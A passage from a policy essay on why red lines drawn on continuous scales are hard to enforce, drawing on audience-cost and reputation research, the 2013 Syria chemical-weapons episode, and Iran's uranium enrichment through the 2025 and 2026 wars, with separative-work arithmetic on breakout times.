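Just after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with the way Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the crisis. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, although some hawkish Conservatives may have gently pressed him to go. The Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29 percent in July 1956 to 39 percent the following March.

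These polls can't rule out a small audience cost. Many Britons disliked the ultimatum, and their relief when Eden's government abandoned it could have hidden some irritation at the broken threat. But any such irritation did the government little visible harm.

President Jimmy Carter's handling of the Iran hostage crisis hurt him politically, but Americans had turned hawkish before he threatened military action in April 1980, and they mostly blamed him for being weak and ineffective. After a rescue mission failed that month, 65 percent said he should have tried it earlier. Pollsters never asked whether people minded the gap between Carter's threats and his actions, so nobody can say how much that gap hurt him.

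Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012) is similarly sceptical about audience costs in great-power crises. In Slantchev's summary, Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders avoid statements that would tie their hands, and that opponents ignore such statements anyway. Slantchev finds these claims hard to reconcile, because leaders would have no reason to avoid public commitments if they were worthless, and opponents would be foolish to ignore them if they did tie leaders' hands.

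Slantchev also finds support for the theory of audience costs in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling with threats over Morocco. When Germany settled for what the public saw as a humiliating defeat, the government "ended up paying a huge political price". Germany wasn't a democracy, so the case also undercuts the claim that audience costs mainly help democracies.

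The theory might even predict a shortage of punished leaders. Kenneth Schultz argued in 2001 that leaders who know an empty threat would ruin them won't make one, so historians will find no cases of punishment. Snyder and Borghard think this goes too far, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and the consequences can then be observed. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, are unconvinced by both the theory and the case against it. They point out that a leader who planned to exploit public anger would be unlikely to write the plan down, since voters who learned of it would be less likely to react as planned.

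*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) tries to address the problem of missing cases by estimating each country's audience costs from data on its disputes. It finds that higher costs make a country more willing to start a dispute, because it expects to stand firm and the other side to back down. Higher costs also deter opponents from starting disputes, and this effect is larger, so the net result is more peace. This is useful evidence from outside survey experiments, but its reliability depends on how well the model explains why states behave as they do.

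The surveys and the case studies are probably more compatible than they seem. People dislike an empty threat when somebody points it out, but in a real crisis they care more about whether the war is a good idea.

### Why a smooth scale makes retreat cheaper

Leaders seldom make threats that leave them no way out. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises that found no case in which a threat created a commitment that the side making it didn't already have. Leaders stayed vague about what they would do and what would trigger it. Afterwards a leader could say that the threat hadn't covered the opponent's action, or that a minor measure such as an Olympic boycott had fulfilled the threat.

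A red line on a continuous scale provides an excuse of this kind even if the leader never planned one. In the earlier example, a defender who weighs only the next step enforces a line against a step of 5 only if *V* exceeds 25. Suppose *V* consists entirely of audience costs, which are proportional to the share of voters who think a breach happened and reach 40 when the breach is undeniable. The threat then binds only if more than 62.5 percent of voters think a breach happened. Against a step of 1, *V* must exceed 29, and the required share rises to 72.5 percent. Smaller steps are also harder to detect, so the leader has to convince more voters with weaker evidence.

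The government often controls that evidence too. The public can see tanks cross a border on television, but it usually depends on officials and inspectors to learn how far a rival has moved along a technical scale. A president who doesn't want to act can call the readings preliminary and ask for more tests. Levendusky and Horowitz found that audience costs shrink the most in a similar situation.

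An exact limit takes away some of these excuses. If the limit is 50 and inspectors everyone trusts measure 51, the leader can't deny the breach. But the leader can still say that one unit isn't worth a war, and the Suez polls suggest that voters who never wanted the war will readily agree.

Deadlines are also points on a continuous scale. Casler and Clark (2021), in *Trade Rage*, describe how President Donald Trump, after threatening China with higher tariffs, announced on 1 December 2018 that he was delaying an increase until at least early March. By 25 February he had extended the March deadline indefinitely, so it is hard to say on which day he backed down.

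A rival can anticipate all this. If it expects the leader to have an easy excuse, it has little reason to think that speaking publicly binds the leader.

### American opinion and the Syria decision

Most Americans opposed a strike on Syria in September 2013, so Obama's retreat is close to the case Snyder and Borghard were looking for. He did not attack, although a strong audience cost should have pushed him to do so despite public opposition.

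Some people who opposed the strike may still have thought Obama looked weak for not following through on his threat, so their opposition doesn't show that breaking it did him no political harm. A poll on his general handling of Syria wouldn't isolate that reaction, because the people who disapproved could include hawks who wanted a strike and doves who thought he should never have threatened one. Obama was also in his second term and couldn't run again, so he had less to lose than Eden or Carter, and the disarmament deal gave him an unusually good excuse for not striking.

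Obama's decision to propose the strike despite its unpopularity is the better evidence for some domestic pressure. He proposed it only after Ghouta, when officials could no longer say they were still establishing the facts. This is what to expect if audience costs depend on how clearly a rival has crossed the line. But Ghouta was also a far worse crime than the earlier attacks, and Obama might have wanted to punish it even if he had never mentioned a red line.

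## Whether backing down damages a reputation for resolve

A leader who escapes punishment at home for an empty threat may still lose a reputation for resolve abroad. Political scientists use this term for other governments' opinions, based on past conduct, about how much a state or its leader will risk in a dispute. If a retreat damages that reputation, the damage adds to *V*, just as domestic penalties do. Supporters of a strike on Syria made this argument in 2013. According to *Selling Schelling Short*, opponents replied that "a generation of scholarship" had made such worries "silly".

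### Why a retreat might be costly

Schelling gave the classic version of the argument in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He wrote that the United States had lost thirty thousand dead in Korea "to save face" and that it was "undoubtedly worth it". He valued face as the Soviet Union's expectation that Americans would fight, and cared little for it as national pride. He argued that if the Soviets could take California, nothing would convince them that Oregon was off limits.

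*Selling Schelling Short* argues that Schelling meant something narrower than that every retreat weakens every other commitment. His reasoning works best when the same two sides will keep bargaining, because a concession now changes what the other side asks for later. He also said that saving face isn't always worth it. The narrower version fits a rival advancing along a continuous scale well, since each step opens another round of bargaining with the same defender.

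In *Fighting for Credibility*, Harvey and Mitton (2016) look for such effects in American confrontations with weaker states after the Cold War. When NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces in August 1995, their commander, Ratko Mladić, accepted two of its three demands but refused to pull his heavy weapons back from Sarajevo. NATO had backed down or stopped early before, so he had grounds to expect it to do so again. He gave way only after NATO paused the bombing and then resumed it for another nine days. Three years later, before NATO's 78-day bombing campaign over Kosovo, the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević told an American envoy he was sure that any bombing would be "very polite".

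Harvey and Mitton explain Syria in a similar way. Each unanswered gas attack weakened Obama's threat and encouraged a bigger attack, until the one on Ghouta passed a tipping point and Washington had to respond. Assad then gave up his declared weapons because, after Kosovo and Iraq, he couldn't be sure that an American strike would stay small.

The American record can explain almost any response to a threat, including both Milošević's doubt and Assad's belief. Harvey and Mitton concede that unless someone fixes the weight of each factor in advance, the theory can fit any case after the fact. They also infer much of Assad's reasoning from his actions.

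If reputations belong to leaders more than to countries, an election might repair the damage. Danielle Lupton tested part of this idea with a survey experiment in *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*. The state's existing reputation and its interest in the issue consistently affected how people judged a new leader, in combination with what the leader then said and did. A new leader therefore seems to inherit part of a reputation and build the rest. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth found that personal reputations matter more when leaders have more influence. An American president, with wide control over the use of force, should therefore have more personal reputation at stake than a prime minister in a shaky coalition.

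### Why a retreat might cost very little

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer draws on psychology to argue that leaders attribute an opponent's behaviour to character when they dislike it and to circumstances when they like it. They welcome a rival's retreat, so they attribute it to circumstances and don't expect the rival to back down again. On this theory an adversary can earn a reputation for toughness but not for weakness, as Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo explain in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). The rival's own allies dislike the retreat, so the same psychology suggests that they might attribute it to character.

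Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) looks at what leaders said during the crises over Munich, Berlin and Cuba. Press found that the leaders judged a threat by whether the adversary had the forces to act and enough at stake to use them, and almost never by whether it had kept its word before. Press concludes that states waste the "blood and wealth" they spend on a record of keeping commitments. Ted Hopf had earlier found that Soviet leaders drew no lessons about Europe or East Asia from American behaviour in peripheral regions.

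A government can count its adversary's tanks, up to a point, but it can't directly observe how much the adversary cares about an island. Past behaviour is one of the few clues. A rival that watches Britain give up several colonies may conclude that Britain doesn't value colonies, and later say only that "Britain has no real interest here". Press's method would tend to record this as a judgment about interests, although it was based on past conduct. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, Press accepted that such reasoning would count as reputation but paid much less attention to it.

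### Looking before the crisis

The case studies also have a selection problem, because they examine only disputes that became crises. A state with a strong reputation may never face a challenge, so its successes leave no crisis to study. When a crisis occurs, the challenger has already taken the defender's past into account, so its leaders talk mostly about new information, such as troop movements and the latest diplomatic note. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue in War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* that reputation should therefore affect whether crises start more than who wins them.

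Before Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982, its foreign minister believed that Britain would negotiate rather than fight, because he thought it had done so since Suez, most recently over Rhodesia. Argentine officials discussed this history before the invasion, so a historian who read only the records from the crisis itself would miss it. The example also shows how badly such inferences can turn out, since Britain sent a fleet and won.

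To get around the problem, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted new disputes. Their data set contains 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. If a country yielded without using force, they gave it a bad-reputation score of 1 in the following year and lowered the score by 0.1 a year until it reached zero. They then estimated how likely other states were to start a dispute with that country, controlling for power, distance, alliances, regime type and, in most tests, the number of disputes it had recently been in.

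| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not yielding for ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the state it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory for ten years, against a victory last year | 50% higher |

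A change of leader made no detectable difference, which is awkward for the hope that an election wipes the slate clean.

This is much better evidence than a handful of crises. But a doubled risk can still be small. If a neighbour has a 1 in 200 chance of starting a dispute each year, yielding raises that to roughly 1 in 100. Some of the correlation may have nothing to do with reputation. A government close to collapse will probably yield more often and attract more challengers, even if nobody remembers its last retreat. One version of the test controls for lasting differences between pairs of countries, but it can't control for temporary weakness like this.

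Fighting to protect a reputation can also backfire. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice* describes research by Joshua Schwartz, who found that a war such as Vietnam can leave the public and its leaders so weary that the state becomes less willing to fight the next one.

### How observers judge resolve

Experiments can separate past actions from the factors that usually accompany them. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features of a hypothetical case to isolate the effect of each. Ordinary citizens relied heavily on past actions and signals, as well as on the capabilities and stakes that Press emphasizes.

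Although citizens don't decide whether to invade, a separate group of elite decision-makers interpreted costly signals much as the public did. Kertzer's 2022 review of 162 paired experimental treatments also found that political scientists exaggerate the gap between elites and the public. A more serious problem is that leaders usually decide with advisers. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups start with a higher opinion of an adversary's resolve than individuals do, and revise it less when new information arrives. If cabinets behave like these groups, one retreat may change their opinion less than it changes that of someone answering a survey alone.

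The same trio's 2018 working paper, "Are Red Lines Red Herrings?", examines reputations after real events in Crimea and Syria. It uses surveys of four samples drawn from foreign decision-makers, foreign publics and American scholars of international relations. The results suggest that the scholars may underestimate how much reputation the United States lost by backing down. Kertzer's October 2025 CV lists no published version under that title. Because the 2021 article is a separate study, it doesn't confirm the Syrian result. A foreign official can also say in a survey that America looks weak and never act on that opinion.

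### The moment after a breach

Altman studied declassified records on eleven red lines from the Cuban Missile Crisis and argues that a defender can still gain from a red line it doesn't enforce, though people on both sides of this debate tend to treat such a line as a plain failure. Just after a breach, the violator doesn't know whether punishment is coming. During this "window of credibility", the defender can offer restraint in exchange for a concession. It has to move quickly, because each day without a response makes punishment look less likely.

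In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba. American spy planes found them in October. Kennedy blockaded the island rather than bomb the missiles, kept open the possibility of an attack, and offered a promise not to invade if the Soviets removed the missiles. On 27 October a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane. Kennedy again held back, while his brother Robert warned the Soviet ambassador that pressure to retaliate was growing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles.

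Nobody can say exactly how much the fear of retaliation contributed, because Kennedy also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Altman acknowledges that this concession and the wider risk of war both played a part. His finding concerns only credibility within a single crisis, so a state that trades away its punishment could still damage its reputation for the next crisis.

The Syrian disarmament deal looks like a similar trade, in which Syria gave up weapons in return for US restraint. A defender can probably get less for its restraint on a continuous scale, because a rival that has moved from 50 to 51 has little reason to fear an attack and won't give up much to avoid one. Altman also found that defenders often do best with a clear demand and an ambiguous punishment, but Obama's original warning was ambiguous about both.

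### Did Syria encourage Russia?

Russian troops seized Crimea in February 2014, about six months after Obama put off the strike. The columnist Marc Thiessen, quoted in *America's Reputation*, wrote that Putin expected no real consequences in Ukraine "because there were no costs in Syria". In February 2016, Laurent Fabius, who had just left office as French foreign minister, called the American decision "a turning point" for Ukraine and Crimea as well as the Middle East, according to *A Turning Point for Syrian War, and U.S. Credibility*.

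Fabius was foreign minister when France was ready to strike, so his account is good evidence of French anger but not of what Putin was thinking. Russian records from early 2014 that discuss Syria as a reason to act would be more useful, but none seem to be public. Even if Putin mentioned Syria in such a record, that wouldn't prove he would have left Crimea alone after an American strike.

Putin had more immediate reasons to seize Crimea. Ukraine's pro-Russian president had just fled Kyiv, and Crimea was the home of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, when the United States was clearly willing to use force and had troops fighting in both Iraq and Afghanistan.

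The dispute data don't support the claim either. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measured challenges to the country that had backed down, but Russia attacked Ukraine, not the United States. They also found that backing down in disputes that weren't about territory had a much smaller effect on later territorial challenges, and this effect fell just short of statistical significance. Their method may not even count the United States as the side that yielded in 2013, since Syria gave up the weapons.

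One writer in War on the Rocks accepts that past behaviour probably influences potential adversaries, but rejects the idea that America must intervene in one country to coerce another. That seems about right for Crimea. Backing down in Syria may have made Putin slightly more confident, but there is no good evidence that it changed his decision to seize Crimea.

The evidence for other supposed consequences is no better. According to Harvey and Mitton, Obama had wanted a strike partly as a message to Iran and North Korea. Iran accepted an interim nuclear agreement that November. Sanctions and existing talks are a more likely explanation for the agreement than events in Syria, but the agreement makes it hard to claim that the retreat emboldened Iran.

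The effect on France is easier to establish. Lewis and Tertrais describe how the United States, France and Britain tried to coordinate their warnings before Ghouta, but their response became disorganized. Tertrais was still discussing the resulting rift on a War on the Rocks (2018) podcast nearly five years later. A joint American, British and French strike on Syria prompted that podcast, so the rift hadn't ended military cooperation. By then the United States and France both had new presidents. French complaints were also partly about being left exposed by a sudden change of plan, which concerns reliability as much as resolve.

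### What a breach on a smooth scale reveals

In formal models of reputation, a challenger learns how resolved a defender is by making a demand, because less resolved defenders accept it and more resolved ones refuse. The challenger learns very little from a tiny demand, since almost every defender accepts it.

Suppose observers think a defender is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute. At a border, a resolute defender would enforce its line nine times in ten and an irresolute one twice in ten. If the defender does nothing after a crossing, observers should lower their estimate of the chance that it is resolute from 50 percent to 11 percent. For a line on a continuous scale, suppose the resolute defender would enforce only three times in ten and the irresolute one once in ten. Doing nothing would then lower the estimate only to 44 percent.

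But small failures can add up. If observers treat each one as new evidence, eight in a row lower the chance to 12 percent, nearly as low as it would be after abandoning the border once. If observers think any sensible government would ignore steps of that size, they learn no more from the eighth failure than from the first.

But if the defender has publicly announced a line, tolerating even a small step past it suggests that the defender's *V* is too low to justify enforcement. Observers might then doubt its other arbitrary lines while still expecting it to defend a border.

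No study discussed here tests any of this directly. The dispute data record threats, displays and uses of force, so a government that quietly lets a rival pass a technical limit won't appear in them as having yielded. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* offers a hint, because its model implies that choices few people notice don't affect reputation. But it concerns domestic decisions, such as President Ronald Reagan's dismissal of striking air traffic controllers in 1981. A more direct experiment would tell some people that a state had ignored troops crossing a border and others that it had ignored a move from 50 to 51 that crossed an announced limit, then ask both groups what the state would do next time.

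## Israeli and American red lines on Iranian enrichment

In 2012 Israel announced a limit on Iran's uranium enrichment. Iran passed it in 2021, but Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites until 2025. That delay makes Iran a useful test of how much a stated number on a continuous scale influences the decision to use force.

### Why enrichment percentages mislead

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. To raise the share of uranium-235, engineers turn uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge adds so little, a plant connects many in chains. The plant produces a small amount of enriched uranium and a larger amount of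 waste that still contains some uranium-235.

The standard measure of the effort is separative work. Suppose a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *T* kilograms of waste, and the fractions of uranium-235 in them are *f*, *p* and *t*. The work is

*W* = *P*·*V*(*p*) + *T*·*V*(*t*) − *F*·*V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

The function *V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. Since no uranium disappears, *F* = *P*(*p* − *t*)/(*f* − *t*) and *T* = *F* − *P*. Engineers express the result in separative work units.

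If the waste always contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, making one kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium and 193 units of work. For a first bomb, Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, cite a conservative estimate of 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. On the same assumption about waste, the formula gives these figures for 25 kilograms at 90 percent:

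| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work still to do | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 5,460 kg | 4,820 units | 0% |
| 5% | 477 kg | 1,390 units | 71% |
| 20% | 114 kg | 460 units | 90% |
| 60% | 38 kg | 110 units | 98% |

A state that has enriched uranium to 5 percent, roughly the level in power plant fuel, has already done most of the work of reaching 90 percent. Enrichment consists mainly of removing uranium-238, and the plant removes most of it early. It discards almost 5,000 kilograms of material between natural uranium and 5 percent, but only about 13 kilograms between 60 and 90 percent.

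The result depends somewhat on how much uranium-235 is left in the waste. A state in a hurry could leave the waste from the last step at 20 percent uranium-235. It would then need 44 kilograms of 60 percent uranium instead of 38, but only about half as much further enrichment work.

These figures also determine breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. If its centrifuges can do 5,000 units of work a year, the state would need about 101 days starting from 5 percent uranium, 34 days from 20 percent and 8 days from 60 percent, ignoring the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges. But a limit on the enrichment level would not stop a state from keeping only 5 percent uranium and tripling its centrifuges, which would also cut the time to 34 days.

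The share of enrichment work done can overstate how close a state is to a weapon, because it leaves out the other steps. The state also has to design and build a warhead and, if it wants a usable weapon, fit it to a missile or aircraft. A state with plenty of 60 percent uranium may still be months from a working device.

### The line on the cartoon bomb

On 27 September 2012, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed the UN General Assembly a cartoon of a round bomb with a fuse and drew a red line across it at a mark labelled 90 percent. In *Beyond the Red Line*, Herzog (2012), an Israeli reserve general, complained that the drawing caused confusion because it could mean 90 percent of the way to a bomb or enrichment to 90 percent. He called the first reading a mistake.

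Judging by the arithmetic, it was close to right. Netanyahu also said that Iran had finished the first stage of enrichment and was 70 percent of the way there. His two percentages match almost exactly the shares of separative work done by the time uranium reaches 5 and 20 percent enrichment, so he was probably describing progress through the enrichment work, though few people watching could have known that.

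Even specialists describe the limit differently. Herzog says it bans Iran from having enough uranium enriched to 20 percent for one bomb, and from enriching above 20 percent. Lebovic mentions only the limit on the amount, while Levite and Dalton mention only the limit on the enrichment level. The 20 percent level is less arbitrary than most points on the scale because uranium enriched above it has few legitimate peaceful uses.

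Observers took the permitted amount to be about 240 kilograms. This is more than the 114 kilograms in the table partly because it is the weight of hexafluoride gas, which is only about two-thirds uranium, and partly because it allows for a state that works quickly and wastes more uranium-235.

Iran continued to enrich uranium to 20 percent, but it converted some of it from gas into oxide to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Centrifuges can't enrich oxide. Iran's total production eventually passed 240 kilograms, but the amount it held as gas did not. Lebovic notes that Iran was keeping its enriched uranium below a threshold before it accepted an interim nuclear agreement in late 2013.

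Netanyahu had warned that Iran could finish the second stage of enrichment by the following summer, and Iran chose not to. His red line may have affected how much gas Iran converted, but it probably wasn't the only reason for the conversion. Iran had begun converting gas before his speech, and it wanted reactor fuel. It was also under heavy sanctions and, from 2013, had a new president who wanted a deal.

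The line can also be read less favorably, as permitting everything below it. Herzog saw this problem within three weeks of the speech. If the Iranians took the threat seriously, they could feel safe from attack while they enriched more uranium to 3.5 percent, built and fortified new sites, installed better centrifuges and worked on plutonium, the other route to a bomb. They could also convert the oxide back into gas later, with some delay.

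By the time of the interim agreement, Iran had almost 20,000 centrifuges, up from a couple of hundred about a dozen years earlier. Much of that growth came before Netanyahu's speech, so his red line can't have caused it, but the line didn't prohibit adding centrifuges either. Lebovic argues that adding centrifuges to make low-enriched uranium was as great a proliferation threat as enlarging the 20 percent stock, and the breakout figures support this.

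Both readings are plausible because they concern different parts of the programme. Iran stayed below the number Israel was watching and expanded its capacity elsewhere. In Altman's terms, the line was incomplete, and a more exact number would not have fixed that.

### Capability, decision or bomb

Netanyahu drew his line at capability, meaning the material and equipment for making a bomb. President Obama drew his at the bomb itself, promising that Iran would not get a nuclear weapon. A third possible line lies between these two, at the political decision to build a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) studied public statements by Obama's officials and thought the officials had chosen their words to deter Iran and reassure allies without escalating too soon.

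The choice is largely between having more time and having clearer evidence:

| Line at | How outsiders would know | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Inspectors measure material at declared plants | Months, if other weapons work is unfinished |
| Decision to build | Intelligence on leaders and secret work | Three to six months for a state at the threshold, less any delay in detection |
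| Possession of finished parts | Intelligence on small, hidden workshops | Hours or days before assembly |
| Nuclear test | Instruments detect the explosion | None before the first device, some before a deliverable arsenal |
| Use | Obvious | None |

Levite and Dalton define a nuclear threshold state as one that could make a nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They treat the threshold as a zone within which a state can move. A state can enrich uranium close to weapons grade while its warhead work lags behind, or advance its warhead work while enrichment lags.

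Nuclear material is the easiest early sign of a weapons program to measure, and the IAEA has no routine mandate to investigate warhead design or delivery systems. Inspectors can therefore track a state's progress fairly well until it has enough material for a bomb. The next steps take place in offices and small workshops that inspectors may never see.

A decision to build a weapon may leave no physical trace. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. In 2002 they had wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, which helped justify a war. A government that draws its red line at the decision to build a weapon risks missing that decision or attacking when nobody has made it.

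A nuclear test is much harder to misread. Lebovic cites Jacques Hymans and Matthew Gratias, who conclude that any new nuclear power would almost certainly test, because it would lack Israel's ability to maintain a secret, untested arsenal. If they are right, a test would give outsiders a clear signal, probably while the new arsenal was still small.

Lebovic thinks the best objection is that Iran could hide and disperse a large stock of enriched uranium before testing one device. An attacker would then have more targets to find and have to worry about nuclear retaliation. South Africa shows another problem. In 1977 American and Soviet intelligence found its test site in the Kalahari, and pressure from both governments stopped the test. South Africa then secretly built a handful of bombs anyway.

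Israel had a practical reason to prefer an earlier line. Its air force was less able than the American one to reach Iran and destroy deeply buried plants, so the United States could wait longer. Israel had previously threatened to act before Iran entered a "zone of immunity", where Israeli strikes could no longer destroy Iran's ability to make a bomb, but it did not carry out the threat. The Israeli line was also weakened because Iran could see that Israel's most important ally didn't share it. Herzog thought Netanyahu had made this worse by publicly demanding a similar line from Obama, who then had to refuse publicly.

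### From 20 percent to 60, and then to zero

The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's enrichment far below 20 percent. After the deal broke down, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. This clearly crossed Israel's 2012 line, but Israel launched no air strikes on the enrichment plants. The United States stood by its promise that Iran would not get a weapon.

Going from 20 to 60 percent takes only about 7 percent of the total work to weapons grade, but in the earlier example it cuts breakout time from 34 days to 8. The change in breakout time matters more than the amount of work if a defender needs two weeks to detect a breakout and organise an attack.

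Levite and Dalton think governments facing a threshold state tend to procrastinate. Leaders hope for better information, or at least that nothing will go wrong while they are in office. They also worry that bombing would delay the programme only temporarily and make the other side more determined to build a weapon. Enforcing a red line over one small step would therefore carry high risks without guaranteeing an end to the advance.

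Supporters of a firm limit were still asking for one in 2024, twelve years after Netanyahu's cartoon bomb. In July the US intelligence chief reported that Iran had put itself in a better position to produce a nuclear device, "if it chooses to do so". The next month JINSA, a think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, published *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024), which urged Washington to work out how to identify, declare and enforce a red line.

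The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that shifting red lines in this way badly damages the credibility of the governments that set them. That seems right for lines about enrichment levels. By 2024 Iran had good reason to doubt that enriching past another percentage would trigger an attack, but less reason to conclude that Israel would never attack.

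American policy then shifted toward allowing no enrichment at all. In April 2025 Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, suggested that Iran could keep enriching to 3.67 percent, the limit in the 2015 nuclear deal. A day later he said Iran had to stop enriching. In May he called enrichment itself a red line and ruled out even 1 percent.

A limit of zero enrichment stands out more than one of 20 or 60 percent, but Iran had been enriching uranium for years and had already reached 60 percent. The United States was therefore asking Iran to give up an existing programme. Because Iran was already over the limit, the United States could not show that it was willing to enforce it simply by waiting for Iran to cross it.

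### What set off the attack of June 2025

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and American forces struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began. If Iran enriched all of it further, it would have enough for ten to twelve bombs at 25 kilograms each, depending on how much uranium-235 was left in the waste.

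Having that much material didn't mean Iran had decided to build a bomb. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme halted in 2003. But when Netanyahu announced the attack, he said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons and might have a bomb within months, and he cited the threat from its missiles. Trump rejected his own agencies' assessment and said the American strikes were meant to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity.

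None of the publicly stated lines explains why the attack came in June:

| Stated line | Iran's position when the bombing began |
|---|---|
| Israel, 2012: no bomb's worth of 20% uranium, nothing above 20% | Over the line since 2021 |
| United States, from Obama onwards: no nuclear weapon | No public evidence of a crossing |
| United States, 2025: no enrichment | Already over the line when Washington announced it |

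Levite and Dalton write that Israel went ahead after "apparently" concluding that Iran was moving beyond the threshold towards a weapon. On this account, Israel was enforcing a limit on weapons work, which outsiders can't measure as they can enrichment. Israel may have acted on a false alarm if the American assessment from March was still correct in June, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it was.

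The attack had also become easier. During 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, which might otherwise have retaliated from Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences. Assad, Iran's ally in Syria, fell that December. Trump had given Iran sixty days to reach a nuclear deal, and Israel attacked on day 61. The deadline was also a stated limit, but Israel struck before the United States did, while American and Iranian negotiators still had another meeting planned.

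A better opportunity can lead a defender to attack even when the rival has done nothing new. In the earlier arithmetic, a defender who looks ahead does nothing about a rival at 80, because enforcement would do the defender 30 units of harm and prevent only the remaining 20. If the harm from enforcement falls to 10, the same defender attacks, even though the rival is still at 80 and passed the announced line long ago.

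This fits the timing better than any stated line does. Enrichment still mattered, because a suspected decision to build a bomb would have been much less urgent if Iran had held only a small stock of 5 percent uranium. By enriching to 60 percent, Iran made itself more dangerous and left its adversaries less time to react. When attacking became less risky, Israel had a stronger reason to act than it would have had in 2012.

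The attack may also have weakened the implied promise behind the American line. Levite and Dalton point out that Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping short of the bomb left them vulnerable, especially compared with nuclear-armed North Korea.

### The 2026 war and the missing uranium

A second and broader war began on 28 February 2026. According to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026), the previous year's strikes had brought Iranian enrichment to a standstill, so Iran can't have set off the war by enriching to a new level unless it did so in secret. The disputes over its remaining uranium and its right to enrich in future had been unresolved for months, so they don't explain the war's timing either. The war enforced a broader set of American and Israeli demands than a limit on the enrichment percentage.

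In June American officials read journalists a draft memorandum for ending the war. It required Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium and would have waived sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). This was a concession from the demand that Iran give up its stock. Diluting the 60 percent uranium to 5 percent with natural uranium would multiply the work needed to make a bomb from it by about twelve. But Iran would still own the material and could enrich it again with enough centrifuges.

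The memorandum did not settle the conflict. In October Vice President JD Vance asked Iran for something "meaningful" on its enrichment capacity and questioned why it needed uranium enriched to 60 percent. Al-Monitor could not tell whether he was abandoning the demand for zero enrichment or describing a first step towards it. Vance also wrote to Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's security chief, insisting that any negotiations cover the nuclear issue, according to The Jerusalem Post's *JD Vance stresses nuclear discussion in letter to Tehran*.

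In RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026), published on 11 November, Rezaei says that Iran "will not remove a single atom" of its uranium from the country and has told Russia, a possible destination, of its decision. Large-scale fighting had mostly stopped by then, but the American naval blockade and the disruption of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz continued. On 9 November Trump had called the war "effectively over" militarily. In CBS News' later *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, he says that new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

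Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the uranium survived. Iran has not let inspectors back into the sites bombed in 2025. The IAEA's chief, Rafael Grossi, said in March that a significant amount was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant there on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. In November the agency told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, Reuters reported. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

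Lebovic anticipated in 2016 that, after an attack, Iran would have less reason to admit inspectors, because their findings could help an enemy choose its next targets. The bombing stopped enrichment at the known plants but made any future limit harder to check. Before June 2025, inspectors could state Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium to within a fraction of a kilogram. In its September 2026 report, the agency still relied on the estimate for 13 June 2025 and could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

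## Stepwise limits and snapback in the Iran nuclear deal

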